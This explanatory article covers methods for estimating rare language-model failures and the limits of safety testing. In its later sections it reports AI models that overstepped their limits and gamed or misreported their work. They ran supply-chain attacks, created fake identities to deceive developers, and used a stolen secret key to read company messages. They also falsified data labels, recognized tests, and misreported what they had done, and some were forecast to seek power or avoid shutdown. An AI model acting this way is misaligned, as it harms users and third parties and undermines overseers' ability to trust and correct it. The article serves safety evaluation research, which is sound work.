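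### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. If testers see no failures in 65,536 runs, they can't tell whether the failure rate is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller than that.

The researchers tested how often small language models would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as their next output when given random inputs, such as strings of English words or of characters from computer code. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

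One type of method, importance sampling, deliberately draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right]$$

Here p(x) is how often input x occurs in ordinary use, and q(x) is how often the testers draw it. Suppose a system fails only on inputs that make up one in 100 million of ordinary use, and the testers draw these inputs one time in 100. In 10,000 draws they see about 100 failures. They count each as a millionth of a failure, because they drew these inputs a million times as often as they occur in ordinary use. Their estimate of the failure rate is 100 millionths divided by 10,000, or one in 100 million, which is the true rate.

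However, importance sampling requires the testers to find some failing inputs first, which may be as hard as the search in the previous step. The other type of method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need failing inputs. It records the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would combine to produce the rare output. In one version, the researchers split each record into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both types did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation.

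*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) follows up on this work and reports problems with both types. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no examples, so its estimate falls to zero. Activation extrapolation treats the two parts of each record as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

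The 2026 paper instead splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one input in ten reaches the first level of a danger score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on. Only one input in a billion then reaches the ninth level, but the testers only have to estimate fractions of about a tenth. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing a failure, so it would not help with a system that behaves perfectly until it sees one particular signal.

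### Forecasting the worst case at full scale

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models choose their words partly at random, so a query that they usually refuse may get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It lets testers measure how close each query came to causing a failure, even if they never see a failure.

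The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If p is the probability for the worst of n queries, then

$$-\ln(-\ln p) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

where α and β are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in 100 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 gets one in every 10,000 tries. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4 while the number of queries grew tenfold. If this continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will succeed one time in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in ten. The testers can forecast this danger from the first 1,000 queries, although they would probably not have seen a single harmful answer.

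To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries meant to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low is the worse mistake for safety, and the method made that mistake 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

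They also forecast how often models with different instructions would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. On individual questions, forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what it would do in a real task.

A system can also be risky even if no single query is especially dangerous. If a million queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there will be about ten harmful answers. Jones and colleagues found this pattern too.

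Their method assumes that queries in real use resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, while popular models answer billions. The method also needs a trend to extrapolate. The deceptive ordering system has practically no chance of stealing on any ordinary order, so its ten riskiest orders would give no warning of the theft.

### Systems that recognize a test

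These estimates are unreliable if a system behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it. Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm false data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the falsification rate with those instructions is 1.5 in 10,000.

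But the model mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The bound may be correct for test runs and still be no evidence about runs in which the model thinks the consequences are real.

Testers can't exclude the runs in which a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores suggest developers are losing ground, because such tests become more misleading over time. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

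A more realistic test is harder to recognize. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding work and had Astra continue each one from the start of the last turn. Another model simulated the tools' replies. A judge that had to pick out the real continuation chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's runs but still much more often than in the original work (0.76%).

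### Reporting what remains unknown

The hospitals' final report should set each result beside what it leaves open. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Test | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 random orders from last year | No serious mistakes | How the system handles new drugs, or orders during a logging crash |
| 40,000 automated attacks and 200 hours of work by human testers | Three failures, all since repaired | Whether another method or a larger budget would find more |
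| Forecast for 100 million orders | About a 2% chance of failure on the riskiest order | Whether the trend continues that far and the mix of orders stays the same |
| Check of the system's written reasoning | Signs that it recognized a test in 4% of runs | How often it recognized a test without writing so |

The result in the first row meets the hospitals' limit of one in 100,000 for orders like last year's. The hospitals can use the last column to see where they need protection that doesn't depend on the test results, such as a daily payment limit.

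### Failures in 2026 that needed no crafted input

On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a test of OpenAI's models. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people use. The models had to solve a very difficult cybersecurity problem. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Nobody asked the models to attack anything outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

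Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*), so its result is less informative.

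Earlier results in OpenAI's system card suggest that clearer instructions greatly reduce attacks on outside targets. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, which still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate. Both observed rates are lower than the later 29.2%, so they should not be treated as the same measurement.

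Many of the failures may therefore have come from treating anything not forbidden as allowed. OpenAI similarly describes most misbehaviour in its coding tasks as overeagerness to finish combined with a permissive reading of instructions. But this can't explain all of AISI's results. Astra often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead even though it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic. In other runs, Eastern Eye reports, it reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway.

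AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have acted this way because it detected the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But other models have attacked real targets. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs with real internet access. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. The programmer Simon Willison was not surprised, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the classifiers.

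OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to make a model persistent without making it overstep its limits.

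None of these reports describes an input that someone optimized to make a model misbehave. AISI did design its simulation to be tempting, and a hard task with an open internet connection is not typical. But the 54,218 coding tasks were ordinary work, and Astra still received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages.

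Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks. On this distribution, it would meet a limit of one serious failure in 1,000 tasks but exceed a limit of one in 10,000. In AISI's simulation, it would exceed both by a wide margin. The tests don't show whether Astra would fail a whole-system standard, because AISI had removed safeguards that would normally be in place. But the model on its own fails standards far weaker than agreement on every input, and the testers did not need an adversarial input to show this.
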